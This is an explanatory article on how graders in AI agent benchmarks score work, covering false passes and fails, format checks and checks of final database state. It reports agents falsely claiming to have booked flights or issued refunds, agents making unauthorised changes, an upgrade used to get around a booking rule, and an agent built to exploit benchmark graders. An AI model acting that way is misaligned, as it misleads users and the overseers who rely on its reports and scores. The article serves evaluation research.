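# Validity of grading methods in evaluations of AI agents

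## How a grader turns an agent's work into a score

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools over many steps, together with the software that runs it. Agents book travel, repair software, search the web and manage customer accounts. How well they do this is usually measured with an evaluation, in which someone gives the agent a task and grades what it did. A benchmark is a collection of such tasks with a common scoring rule, and its main result is normally a pass rate, the share of attempts that passed. The pass rate depends on both the agent and the procedure that decides what counts as a pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in tasks and grading that could overstate or understate an agent's performance by as much as 100% in relative terms.

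### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI booking agent for a flight from New York to Seattle on 20 May. The agent has tools for searching flights, reading the customer's profile and writing to the reservations database. The task consists of the customer's request and a statement of what would fulfil it. An attempt is one run at the task, and evaluators usually make several because a model's output varies from run to run. The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies the tools and instructions and runs the loop in which the model picks an action, receives the result and picks again. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. The transcript is the full record of an attempt, including its messages, tool calls, reasoning and results.

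Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. In its example, a flight-booking agent tells the customer at the end of the transcript, "Your flight has been booked." The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, and the agent's claim about it may be false.

Agents often make false claims of this sort. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 attempts by eight model families on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In 45% of failed airline attempts and 47% of failed shop attempts, the agent ended by falsely claiming to have completed something, such as a refund that appeared nowhere in the database. The figure was only 3% for the telephone company,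 where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently. Advani classified the closing messages by matching word patterns, which is crude, but human readers agreed with the classification in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

The remaining part is the grader, the procedure that turns an attempt into a pass, a fail or a score. It may be a script, a person, or another language model, called a model judge. Querying the database lets a grader catch those failed attempts, all of which would pass if it relied on the agent's closing message.

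### Form, substance, outcome and route

Say the airline wants the agent to finish with a confirmation that gives the flight, date and fare in a fixed layout. A format check tests whether the message parses, has the required fields or contains a string that the grader expects. Substance is whether the content is correct and adequate, however the agent expresses it. Here, the confirmation should give the flight the customer asked for, on the right day, at the fare the airline charges. A chatty reply such as "You're all set for the 8:15 on the 20th, $312" may have the right substance and still fail a format check that expects a structured record. A correctly formatted record may still give the wrong date. Even if both format and substance are right, the confirmation is useless to the customer if the agent never called the booking tool, because the outcome, a booked flight, is missing.

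The distinction between substance and outcome is clear for bookings but less clear in other tasks. When the task is to write a report, the report is the outcome, so the grader has no database to check and has to judge the substance of the report itself.

In practice, graders often combine these checks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original benchmark of this family, in which an attempt passes only if the final database is identical to a goal state and the agent's messages contain certain required strings. In one shop task, the customer returns a water bottle and wants to know how much money each of two options would save. To pass, the agent must make that return and no other change, and must write "54.04" and "41.64" somewhere in its replies. The database comparison checks the outcome, while the string match checks form as a stand-in for substance, so an agent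 that wrote the two amounts out in words would fail even though it had informed the customer just as well.

The agent's route to its result is separate from all of these. An agent might create exactly the right reservation but charge the customer's card without asking for the confirmation that the airline's rules require. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their grader would miss this, since an agent can submit a return without the customer's explicit consent and still pass. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found violations of procedure behind 27% to 78% of the successes that τ-bench reported. In its guide, Anthropic nevertheless advises evaluators to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took, reasoning that agents regularly find valid paths that the designers did not foresee. The two positions can be reconciled because Anthropic is objecting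 to graders that demand a fixed sequence of tool calls. An evaluator can drop that demand and still fail an agent that charges a card without permission.

### From ability to verdict

The evaluator runs the booking task to learn whether the agent can handle bookings. If the grader returns a pass, the evaluator infers that the agent did the task, and from this that it has the ability. Zhu and colleagues have a term for the validity of each inference. Outcome validity means that the grader returns a pass if and only if the agent did the task. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the evaluator set out to measure.

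Because both definitions say "if and only if", each link can fail in two ways. The grader may pass an attempt that left no reservation, or fail one that left a correct reservation. On the task side, an agent that knows nothing about air travel may succeed through a shortcut, and a competent agent may fail because the booking tool is down. Zhu and colleagues cite a similar obstacle in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, where limits on how often agents could query the sites stopped them from completing their work.

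Zhu and colleagues' best-known example is harder to classify as a failure of either task validity or outcome validity. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the goal state is an unchanged database. An agent that returns only empty replies therefore passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, which is higher than the score of an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model when the benchmark appeared. Zhu and colleagues present this as a failure of task validity, but in their list of findings, the checks it violates are checks of outcome validity. Both readings are defensible, and choosing between them requires the designers to specify what counts as completing the task. If the agent only had to leave the database unchanged, the empty agent succeeded, and the task is a poor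 test of ability. If the agent had to tell the customer that the ticket cannot be changed, the grader was wrong to pass it.

Zhu and colleagues found that seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity and also that seven had problems with outcome validity. They turned their criteria into a design tool, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

The term "validity" comes from psychological and educational testing, where its meaning is stricter than in everyday speech. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article that is still a standard statement of the idea, Messick argued that validity is a property of what a test's scores mean, not of the test itself. A score on the airline tasks might be good evidence that an agent leaves databases in the right state but poor evidence that it treats customers properly. Messick also described two ways that irrelevant features of a test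 distort its scores. Needlessly difficult prose in a history exam makes poor readers' scores too low, and accidental clues in a test's questions make some people's scores too high. Similarly, a grader adds irrelevant difficulty if it fails a correct booking over the layout of a date, and irrelevant easiness if it passes an empty reply.

Validity is also distinct from reliability, which is whether a measurement comes out the same when repeated. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 attempts on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench and had a model judge, the small model GPT-4.1 mini, grade each transcript twice. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with a goal state, on only 56.2% of attempts. To determine which grader was wrong, two people labelled 120 of the attempts without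 seeing any grader's verdict. In 11 of these, the agent had made a change that the policy did not allow, such as cancelling a reservation it should have refused to cancel. The judge passed all 11, an error that averaging its verdicts over ten runs would not have fixed, even though the resulting score would have been steadier.

### False passes, false fails and the observed pass rate

A false pass is an attempt that the grader passes even though the agent did not do the task, and a false fail is an attempt that the grader fails even though the agent did the task. These terms are less ambiguous than "false positive" and "false negative", which swap meanings depending on whether the grader is meant to detect successes or faults.

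Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* gives a plausible case of a false fail. A customer on τ²-bench wanted to change flights on a basic economy ticket. The airline does not allow this, so the benchmark's expected response was a refusal. But the policy let any passenger upgrade the cabin, and passengers in the higher cabin could change flights, so the model upgraded the ticket and then changed the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic considers the solution legitimate, but concedes that in other contexts a clever path around an intended constraint could count as gaming the rules. An airline that intended to prevent such changes even after an upgrade would probably agree with the failing score.

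Two rates describe how prone a grader is to each error. Sensitivity, written q₁, is the share of true successes that it passes. Specificity, q₀, is the share of true failures that it fails. If θ is the agent's true success rate, the pass rate that the evaluator should expect to observe is

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The first term counts the real successes that the grader passes, and the second counts the failures that it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out this relation for model judges, building on a 1978 result by Rogan and Gladen about imperfect tests. The relation holds equally for scripts and human graders. With good estimates of q₁ and q₀, an evaluator can also solve it for θ.

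Take a grader with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.8, and give each of four agents 100 attempts. On average the results look like this:

| True successes | Passed correctly | False fails | False passes | Observed passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 16 | 34 |
| 60 | 54 | 6 | 8 | 62 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

The agent with a true pass rate of 60% scores 62%, but 14 of its 100 grades are wrong. The score is close to the true rate only because the 8 false passes and 6 false fails nearly cancel. These errors may not matter to someone who only wants the total, but they matter to a developer who reads the failed attempts to find out what to fix, or who trains the next model on the passed ones.

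For the agent with a true rate of 20%, the observed rate is 34%, and almost half of its passes are false. The real gap between the two agents is 40 points, but the observed gap is 28, because the formula for p multiplies any difference in θ by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 0.7 here. This grader overstates the rate of agents whose true rate is below two thirds and understates it for agents above that. If q₁ and q₀ add up to 1, every agent gets the same expected score, so the scores carry no information about the agents' true rates.

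Im's human labels allow these calculations for real graders, though roughly, because they cover only 120 attempts. With the labels weighted to represent all 2,160 attempts, the agents handled the customer's request correctly about 57% of the time. The database comparison gave false passes on 7.0% of attempts and false fails on 11.2%, which implies an observed pass rate of about 53%. The model judge gave false passes on 39.9% and false fails on 1.8%, which implies about 95%. The judge's sensitivity is roughly 0.97 and its specificity roughly 0.08, so a 40-point gap between two agents would appear as a gap of about 2 points.

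All of this assumes that q₁ and q₀ are the same for every agent, but they may differ. Advani found that model judges lean towards "completed" when the transcript contains confident language about completion, whatever the database shows. Agents differ greatly in how often they use such language after failing. On τ²-bench, the share of failures in which the model falsely claimed success ranged from 13% to 79% across models. A judge may therefore have a lower specificity for agents that falsely claim success more often. For example, two agents might have true success rates of 50% and 40%. If a judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 for both, but a specificity of 0.9 for the better agent and 0.5 for the worse, the observed rates would be 50% and 66%, reversing the ranking.

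### Who relies on the scores

Developers use pass rates to find regressions and to choose between models. Anthropic's guide claims that a team with good evaluations can adopt a new model in days, while a team without them faces weeks of testing. AI companies also have safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a specified dangerous ability, and agent evaluations are one way to establish whether it has. Forecasters extrapolate future scores from past ones. As *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes, scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment, and those decisions need inferences beyond the ones in Zhu and colleagues' chain: from ability to usefulness in real work, and from ability to safe use. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model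 benchmarks, warns that weak links between tasks and the abilities they are supposed to measure can misdirect research and leave policy without sound evidence.

Grading errors that raise or lower scores can mislead forecasters, and so can correcting those errors. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. After Anthropic corrected faults in the grading and the tasks and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Kirgis and colleagues attribute a 17% underestimate to overly strict grading. On a chart of progress, the two scores would look like a large gain in ability, although the model had not changed.

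For a company deciding what to release, the harm from a grading error depends on whether it is a false pass or a false fail, and on what the test is for. In a test of whether an agent can break into web servers, a false fail can hide a dangerous ability, and the company may release the model without the safeguards it had promised. A false pass raises a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues found false passes in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on real web vulnerabilities. Its grader credited agents with one type of database attack whenever a particular command appeared in the log, even if the command had not run, which overstated their performance by 32.5%. For the booking agent, a false pass is the more harmful error, because it can lead the airline to put the agent in front of customers, some of whom will go to the airport without a reservation. A false fail keeps a useful agent out of service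 for a while.

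## Checking the format of an answer

Some tasks leave no database changes to inspect, so the grader has only the text the agent returns, such as a number, a name or a short record. The easiest way to grade this text is to check its format, but format checks fail some correct answers and pass some wrong ones. In a few documented cases, these errors were large enough to change which system scored highest.

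### How format checks work

Models usually surround an answer with explanation, so the grader first has to extract it. Many graders do this with a regular expression, a pattern that a program searches for in text. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by the company Hugging Face, graded its mathematics test this way. A model had to finish with "Final answer is", then its answer, then "I hope it is correct." The grader extracted the text between the two phrases, converted it into a mathematical expression and compared that with the reference answer. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) documents errors at every step. The grader extracted nothing when a model ended with "So it's" and a fraction, failed to convert "100%" and intervals, and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

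Whole-string matching, the stricter comparison, passes only answers identical to the reference, although designers often ignore capitalization and punctuation. Even then, "SEA" does not match "Seattle". Substring matching passes any response that contains the reference, so the grader does not need to extract the answer first. τ-bench uses this method when it searches the agent's replies to the shop customer for "54.04".

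For a numerical answer a and a reference r, a common test is whether |a − r| ≤ ε. The tolerance ε is either a fixed amount or a fraction of r. With a tolerance of 0.1% and a reference fare of $312, a grader accepts any answer from $311.69 to $312.31.

When the answer is a record with several fields, the grader can validate it against a schema, a formal description of the fields and the type of value each must hold. A booking schema, for example, might require a flight number, a date written as 2026-05-20 and a fare that is a number. A valid record can still contain wrong values. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) measured both validity and correctness when models turned PDF documents into JSON, a common text format for structured data. In one of its five domains, 90% of the outputs were valid, but the pass rate for content was 12.5%.

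Ferguson and colleagues therefore attach a scoring rule to each field of the schema. The identifier of a credit agreement must match exactly, the principal may differ within a tolerance, and a language model decides whether "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" are the same borrower. With a single matching rule for the whole record, the grader would either mark harmless variation in the name as wrong or accept a wrong digit in the identifier. The grader also distinguishes a field the evaluated model left out from one it filled with invented information.

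Graders can also check the form of a tool call. The agent looking for a flight to Seattle might issue the call search_flights(origin="JFK", destination="SEA", date="2026-05-20"). A character-by-character comparison would fail an agent that put the date first. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* presents a benchmark that avoids this by parsing each call into an abstract syntax tree, a structure that separates the function's name from its parameters and their values. The grader then compares these parts with those of an expected call. According to the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit that runs the benchmark, the parts compared include the names and types of the parameters. The method extends easily to thousands of functions because the grader doesn't need to run them.

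Comparing syntax trees works as long as the designers can predict the right call. They usually can for a single request, but a task with several steps may have many good sequences of calls. For example, one agent might look up the customer's profile before searching for flights while another searches first, and both make the same booking. In September 2024, Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, announced a third version with multi-step tasks and a new grader that checks the state of the simulated services. The leaderboard still used syntax trees for single calls. Salesforce, which worked with the Berkeley team on a speech version of the benchmark, still considers them the gold standard for that purpose.

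The weakest format check confirms only that an output exists, such as a file at the expected path or a non-empty field. It can catch an agent that stopped early, but it does not show whether the work is correct.

Designers choose these checks for practical reasons. Anthropic's guide describes graders written in code as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug. A script can grade thousands of attempts for almost nothing and will return the same verdicts next year, whereas a model judge may change with its next version. A developer whose agent fails can read the rule and see why. People may still disagree about whether the rule is a good one, but they can agree on how the grader applied it.

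### When a wrong format is a true failure

Zhu and colleagues hold that giving the right answer in the wrong format is a true failure if the task stated the format. They point out that users often specify a format, and an agent that ignores it has not done what the user asked. Their checklist for designers therefore includes stating the required format in the task.

The opposing view is that such failures are spurious because they hide an ability the agent has. Hugging Face took this position in 2025 when it replaced its mathematics grader, arguing that a grader meant to measure mathematical ability should not mark correct answers wrong. A few months earlier, the leaderboard's maintainers had defended the old rule in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a forum thread from October 2024 in which ChuckMcSneed asked why a strong model had scored so low. They replied that the model had not followed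 the format shown in the prompt's worked examples, and that a capable model should be able to pick up a format from examples. But they were also considering a looser rule that would focus on "true mathematical capabilities".

Unstated formats are the easiest case to judge. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks on a computer's command line, found tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it at one particular path. Anthropic cites this as a way for an agent to fail through no fault of its own. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, it is not a true failure either, because the rule covers only formats that the task states. An agent in a real job sometimes has to infer a convention, for example from the other scripts in a folder. Designers who want to test this have to put such a clue in the environment. After a run, evaluators can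 use automated scanners to look for ambiguous formats.

The grader may even contradict the instructions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Agents that followed the instructions failed, so they did worse than agents that ignored the stated target. A stated requirement can justify a failing grade only if the grader applies that same requirement.

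No user needs an answer to end with the words "I hope it is correct." A student who wants an integral solved can use the answer without them. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, leaving them out would still count as a failure of instruction-following if the task had demanded them. The maintainers did find that heavily instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to respond to requests, seemed to be losing the ability to copy a format from examples. But this result went into a score for mathematics. Suppose one model solves 80% of the problems but uses the required ending only half the time, whether or not its answer is right. It scores 40%, the same as a model that solves 40% and always uses the ending. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model is bad at mathematics or at copying formats.

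A formatting error is a real failure when another program must read the answer. The hardest schema in ExtractBench has 369 fields and covers company filings with the US securities regulator. None of the six models that Ferguson and colleagues tested produced a valid record for it. A company could not use these records to automate the job, because a financial database cannot load an invalid record, however accurate its figures. The zero is weaker evidence about whether the models understood the filings, because an invalid record earns no credit for any field, and one misplaced bracket therefore loses as much credit as misreading every number.

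How strict a grader should be about format depends on the software around the model. Many applications repair small errors in a record or return it to the model for another attempt. If the deployed system does this, a grader that rejects the first malformed record counts a failure that users would never see. Without such a step, users would see the failure, and a grader that repairs the record hides it.

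Whether to count a format failure therefore depends on what the score is for. An evaluation of underlying ability should accept any form from which a careful reader could recover the answer, and it can report format compliance separately. The Berkeley leaderboard has moved some way in this direction with a separate part on format sensitivity in its fourth version, according to the package page for Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. An evaluation of readiness for use should be as strict as the user or program that will receive the answer. Zhu and colleagues' rule is sound for readiness, provided that somebody needs the stated format. It can mislead in a test for dangerous abilities, because a person who obtained harmful information in the wrong layout could rearrange it.

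### Correct answers that fail

CORE-Bench, the benchmark on reproducing published research, shows how a reasonable numerical rule can reject correct answers. An agent receives a paper's code and data, runs the code and answers questions about the results. To allow for random variation, the benchmark's designers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any number inside a 95% prediction interval, a range intended to contain the result of one further run 95% of the time. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, print code for calculating such an interval from n runs with mean m and standard deviation s:

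m ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 4.30 for three runs. The rule accepted a wider range of answers when the runs varied more. If the runs give 96.1, 96.2 and 96.3, the interval stretches from 95.70 to 96.70. If all three give 96.124991, s is zero and the interval shrinks to that single number, so an agent that rounds to 96.12 fails.

Anthropic's guide mentions a rejection of just this kind, "96.12" where the grader expected "96.124991…". Strict grading of this sort nevertheless explains only part of Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on the benchmark. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, gives the intermediate score:

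| Scaffold | Original grading | After manual regrading |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold for the benchmark | 42% | not reported |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold | 78% | 95% |

The freer scaffold added 36 percentage points under the original grading, and the regrading added 17. Kirgis and colleagues report the second gain as a 17% underestimate, so their figure is in percentage points. In relative terms, the corrected score is more than a fifth higher than the uncorrected one. Strict intervals caused only part of the underestimate. Reviewers who checked the responses by hand marked eight tasks as correct, some of them because the question had more than one valid interpretation, and removed a ninth because its dataset had disappeared from the web. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows both scores for the run, 77.78% before regrading and 95.5% after.

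A later review by Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the original 45 tasks: seven in the grading, three in the wording of the question, one in the reference answer, and four that made the task unsolvable. Grading errors were the most common but affected slightly under half of the faulty tasks. These counts can't be used to divide the 17 points among the types of error, because the review covered more runs and found further errors. The split between scaffold and grading is also inexact, because there is no regraded score for CORE-Agent to show how much the regrading would have added if it had come first.

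It might well have added less. When a grader has sensitivity q₁ and the agent's true success rate is θ, it wrongly fails a share θ(1 − q₁) of all attempts. If false fails caused the whole gap between 78% and 95%, the sensitivity would be about 0.82, and the same grader would lower the score of an agent with a true success rate of 20% by less than 4 points. The best agents scored around 20% when the designers built CORE-Bench, so the fault was hard to notice. Kapoor adds that Opus 4.5 often solved tasks with correct methods the designers had not foreseen, which suggests that the grader's sensitivity also fell as agents improved.

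For the revised benchmark, Nadgir and colleagues loosened the grading rules. The new grader allows for tiny computational differences at the ends of the interval, accepts an unrounded result where the reference answer is rounded, and treats the value true and the word "True" as equal. In one task it accepts either of two line colours, because two plots show the result in different colours. Of 56 failures they classified, two came from rounding and one from a mismatch in format. The most common cause was that the agent had computed the wrong quantity (18 cases), which is the kind of failure the benchmark is meant to find.

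Hugging Face regraded the Open LLM Leaderboard by running its new grader, Math-Verify, on the answers of all 3,751 submitted models. On average, a model got credit for 61 more of the 1,324 problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues cite a slightly higher figure of 5.3% from Kydlíček and Gandenberger's study of the effect of implicit assumptions about answer formats. In the regrading, scores rose most in algebra, by 8.27 points, probably because many algebra answers are sets or matrices, which the old grader handled badly.

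These figures compare one program with another, so a few of the extra passes could be new errors by the more lenient grader. But the examples Hugging Face gives, including "7/9" in an ordinary sentence, are plainly correct answers, and it takes no expert to see that they were wrongly failed. Better parsing has not removed the problem. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) reports that symbolic comparison still fails to handle the variety of ways models write mathematics, and proposes a model judge instead.

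The leaderboard tested models on single questions, but many agent tasks end with the same extraction step, which becomes harder as models reason at greater length. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions. Regular expressions found no answer in 0.6% of responses when the prompt required a fixed format, and in 8.2% when it let the models reason freely before answering.

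Four people then read 1,000 responses and recorded the answer that each model intended. With the fixed format, the regular expressions agreed with these readers almost perfectly, at 97.9 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is complete agreement. With free reasoning, agreement fell to 84.3. A language model trained to extract answers did better, but its agreement with the readers also fell, from 98.4 to 89.7. The readers still agreed with one another at 97.0 on the free-reasoning responses, so a person could usually find the intended answer.

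The extraction errors hid a benefit of reasoning. On one set of questions, the regular expressions gave the models an average score of 57.7% with the fixed format and 57.6% with free reasoning. With the trained extractor, the averages were 58.0% and 60.3%, respectively. Molfese and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters. Larger models may follow formats better, so the size of the effect may differ for current agents.

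### Wrong answers that pass

Substring matching avoids many of these false fails, but it can pass wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, overestimated agents' performance by 5.2% because of faults in its string matching. WebArena uses a model judge for some answers instead, but the judge also makes errors. Zhu and colleagues' checklist describes three ways a wrong response can contain the right string: the response may negate it, as "not refundable" contains "refundable"; the response may list every possible answer; or the string may be so short or common that an agent can guess it.

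The shop task from τ-bench is vulnerable to the second of these. An agent that recites the price difference between every pair of bottles in the shop will include both required amounts without telling the customer which ones matter. Irrelevant text may also match, because "$154.04" contains "54.04". The agent cannot pass the whole task by reciting numbers, since the database comparison still has to succeed, but the part of the grade meant to measure whether it informed the customer no longer does so.

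The same insensitivity to context can cause false fails when a grader searches for forbidden strings. In *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026), an AI agent runs scientific computations on shared clusters, and an optional checker scans each job for prohibited commands. The checker stopped all 30 constructed violations, rejecting 29 and holding one for a person to approve. It also rejected 3 of 14 legitimate jobs. Each of the three contained a comment or documentation describing an action that users must not take, and the checker could not distinguish the warning from the action.

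A numerical tolerance can also be too loose. Liu and colleagues tested another of their graders by planting ten defects in a program that simulates heat flow. One defect made the program calculate in single precision, with about half as many digits as the task required. The grader based its tolerance on the precision it observed in the output, so it allowed larger errors in less precise output and passed the defective program. Setting the tolerance in advance solved the problem.

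Format checks fail most completely when they test only whether an answer exists. In 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that exploited weaknesses in eight well-known benchmarks and scored 100% on six of them without solving a single task (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). The team also examined FieldWorkArena, which tests agents on jobs such as spotting safety problems in factories and warehouses. Its validator confirmed that the last message came from the agent but did not check its content, so any reply would pass. By contrast, the do-nothing agent on τ-bench could pass only tasks in which the right outcome was an unchanged database.

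Tests of misuse long relied on a similar check. In these tests, an evaluator asks a model for help with something harmful to see whether it gives any. Early graders often searched the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counted it as harmful help if they found none. This exaggerated the danger, because vague or nonsensical replies without those phrases counted as help. The check could also understate the danger, because a reply that apologised and then gave real help counted as a refusal.

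StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) grades the substance of a response instead of searching it for refusal phrases. Its grader assesses whether the model refused and, if it did not, how specific and convincing the response is. Methods for getting around refusals often made models less competent too, so a model that had stopped refusing might still give little useful help. AgentHarm (Andriushchenko et al., 2024) applied the idea to agents with tools. It records refusals but also grades how much of a harmful multi-step task the agent completes. An agent that agrees to the request but does the task badly is less dangerous than one that completes it successfully, although a search for refusal phrases would score them the same.

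### Errors that fall on one agent more than another

A format check can change the ranking of agents because the number of points each one loses depends on how it writes its answers. DeepSeek's models usually put the final answer in a box, a standard notation in mathematical typesetting that the Open LLM Leaderboard's old grader could not extract. Under its replacement, Math-Verify, their scores almost tripled and those of the Qwen models more than doubled, while the average gain across all models was under 5 points. The top 20 in mathematics changed substantially. On the overall leaderboard, which combines several tests, the first four places stayed the same, but many models moved by 200 places or more.

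Liu and colleagues found a similar bias when they compared their own system, ASCEND, with a general coding agent. They gave both the same model and documentation, and had each one prepare computing jobs for five sets of requirements, twice per set. ASCEND wrote each job as a structured specification, while the general agent wrote a shell script, a list of commands for the computer to run. Their grader passed all 10 of ASCEND's jobs and 6 of the general agent's 10.

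Inspection showed that the grader was at fault. A specification gives a file's location as a literal string, which a program can easily match, but a script may store part of the location in a variable and refer to the variable later, with the same effect. Liu and colleagues made five corrections to the grader, all of which removed unfair penalties on scripts. When they regraded the same submissions, four changed from fail to pass and both agents scored 10 out of 10. They say the original grades would have led them to claim a forty-point improvement that does not exist.

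The sample is small, and the agents could still differ even though both scored ten out of ten. Liu and colleagues also tested the corrected grader on 17 submissions whose quality they already knew. It rejected all 11 bad ones and accepted five of the six good ones. The good one it rejected was a document that only described prohibited actions. But they had corrected the grader after looking at the outputs in their own comparison, so it may still mishandle scripts written in other ways. They conclude that it needs to be tested on submissions that were not used to correct it before anyone treats it as unbiased.

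## Checking the final state of the environment

When a task asks an agent to change something, the grader can check the final state of the environment, regardless of how the agent worded its reply or ordered its tool calls. But the designers have to decide in advance which final states count as success, and in several well-known benchmarks they excluded correct states or included incorrect ones.

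### How a state check works

The evaluator starts each attempt from the same known state, lets the agent act, and compares the final state with a target. τ-bench compares the airline's whole database with the one a reference solution produces. Other benchmarks check only selected facts. In WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, the grader queries the platform's database for specific content, according to *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024). OSWorld gives agents a full desktop computer and checks each task with a script that inspects files, settings or page elements. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of 224 tasks on enterprise software, grades the difference between the states before and after the run.

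A single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. It grades each task against many weighted checkpoints. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, charts the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes and records the average share of checkpoints met.

The starting state can be wrong too. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the maintainers' account of a large repair of OSWorld, describes a task that asked the agent to paste a screenshot at the cursor. A set-up script pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor had not finished loading, the cursor ended up somewhere else, and the agent faced a different task from the one the grader was written to check.

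The result of a state check depends on what an agent writes and hardly at all on what it reads. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' actions on τ-bench with those of successful reference runs. Each additional deviation in an action that changed the database cut the odds of success by up to 96%, while deviations in lookups had far less effect. This partly reflects where agents go wrong, as the paper concludes, but the grading alone would produce much of the pattern, because an unnecessary lookup doesn't change the database.

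### Why the state outranks the agent's report

A confirmation page in a web shop is weak evidence of an order, because the page may load even if the order failed to save. For tasks that modify data, WebArena therefore checks the back end to confirm that the order exists. Anthropic describes this practice in its guide.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes graders automatically. If comparing states of the environment can settle whether a requirement was met, that comparison decides the result, and nothing in the transcript can overrule it. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because the transcript is the evidence an agent can most easily fake.

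In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a bank customer asks about a fee rebate, and the agent has to verify the customer's identity, which leaves a record in the database. Zhang and colleagues took a successful run and removed only the call that logs the verification and its result. The customer still gave a date of birth and an address in the conversation. A grader written by an ordinary coding agent passed the altered run because it accepted a request for identity details and a reply as proof of verification. The grader written under the state-first rule failed the run because it found no record in the database, and the benchmark's own grader failed it too. Under the rule, the grader still uses the transcript to check things the database cannot show, such as whether the agent looked up the customer's transactions.

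A grader that inspects the environment can still misgrade agents if it checks the wrong part. CVE-Bench's log check searched for the command used in an attack, not for its effect. In this attack, the attacker makes a database pause and infers hidden information from the length of the delay, so only a real delay would have shown that the attack worked. Zhu and colleagues found another fault in the same benchmark, which credited agents when a web application contacted a forbidden server. Agents could contact that server themselves from the same network. Agents passed this check so consistently in trial runs that Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug. Success rates fell by 10% after they closed the shortcut.

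### Three conditions for a sound check

Zhu and colleagues set three conditions for state matching. The target should include every end state that a successful attempt could produce, the check should also cover state that the agent ought to leave alone, and the target should be complex enough that a trivial or random change will not match it. They classify the CVE-Bench log check as a breach of the first condition, but the grader's fault was that it accepted states in which the attack had not happened, not that it left out successful ones. The first condition therefore needs to require that the target include all successful states and no others.

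*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents reach the goal but also make changes the user didn't authorise. Its benchmark has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a set of conditions for the goal and a separate list of authorised changes. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and an agent that also comments on the linked internal ticket makes an unauthorised change. The grader replays the agent's successful writes on the starting state, then checks whether the goal was met and whether every change was authorised.

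Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also made an unauthorised change. Much of this came from deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to forward "the" email when two emails fit the description. These tasks had no goal conditions, so every run met the goal by default, and any change made before asking for clarification counted as unauthorised. On the 156 unambiguous tasks the figure was 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how often a grader that checks only the goal would miss an unauthorised change. Some models made these changes more often than others. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but they made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and 7.5% respectively.

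A grader that compares the whole database with a target state, as τ-bench does, fails a run for any difference. It therefore catches stray changes without a list of changes to look for, but it also fails runs whose differences are harmless. A grader that checks only selected facts can pass runs that made harmful changes elsewhere.

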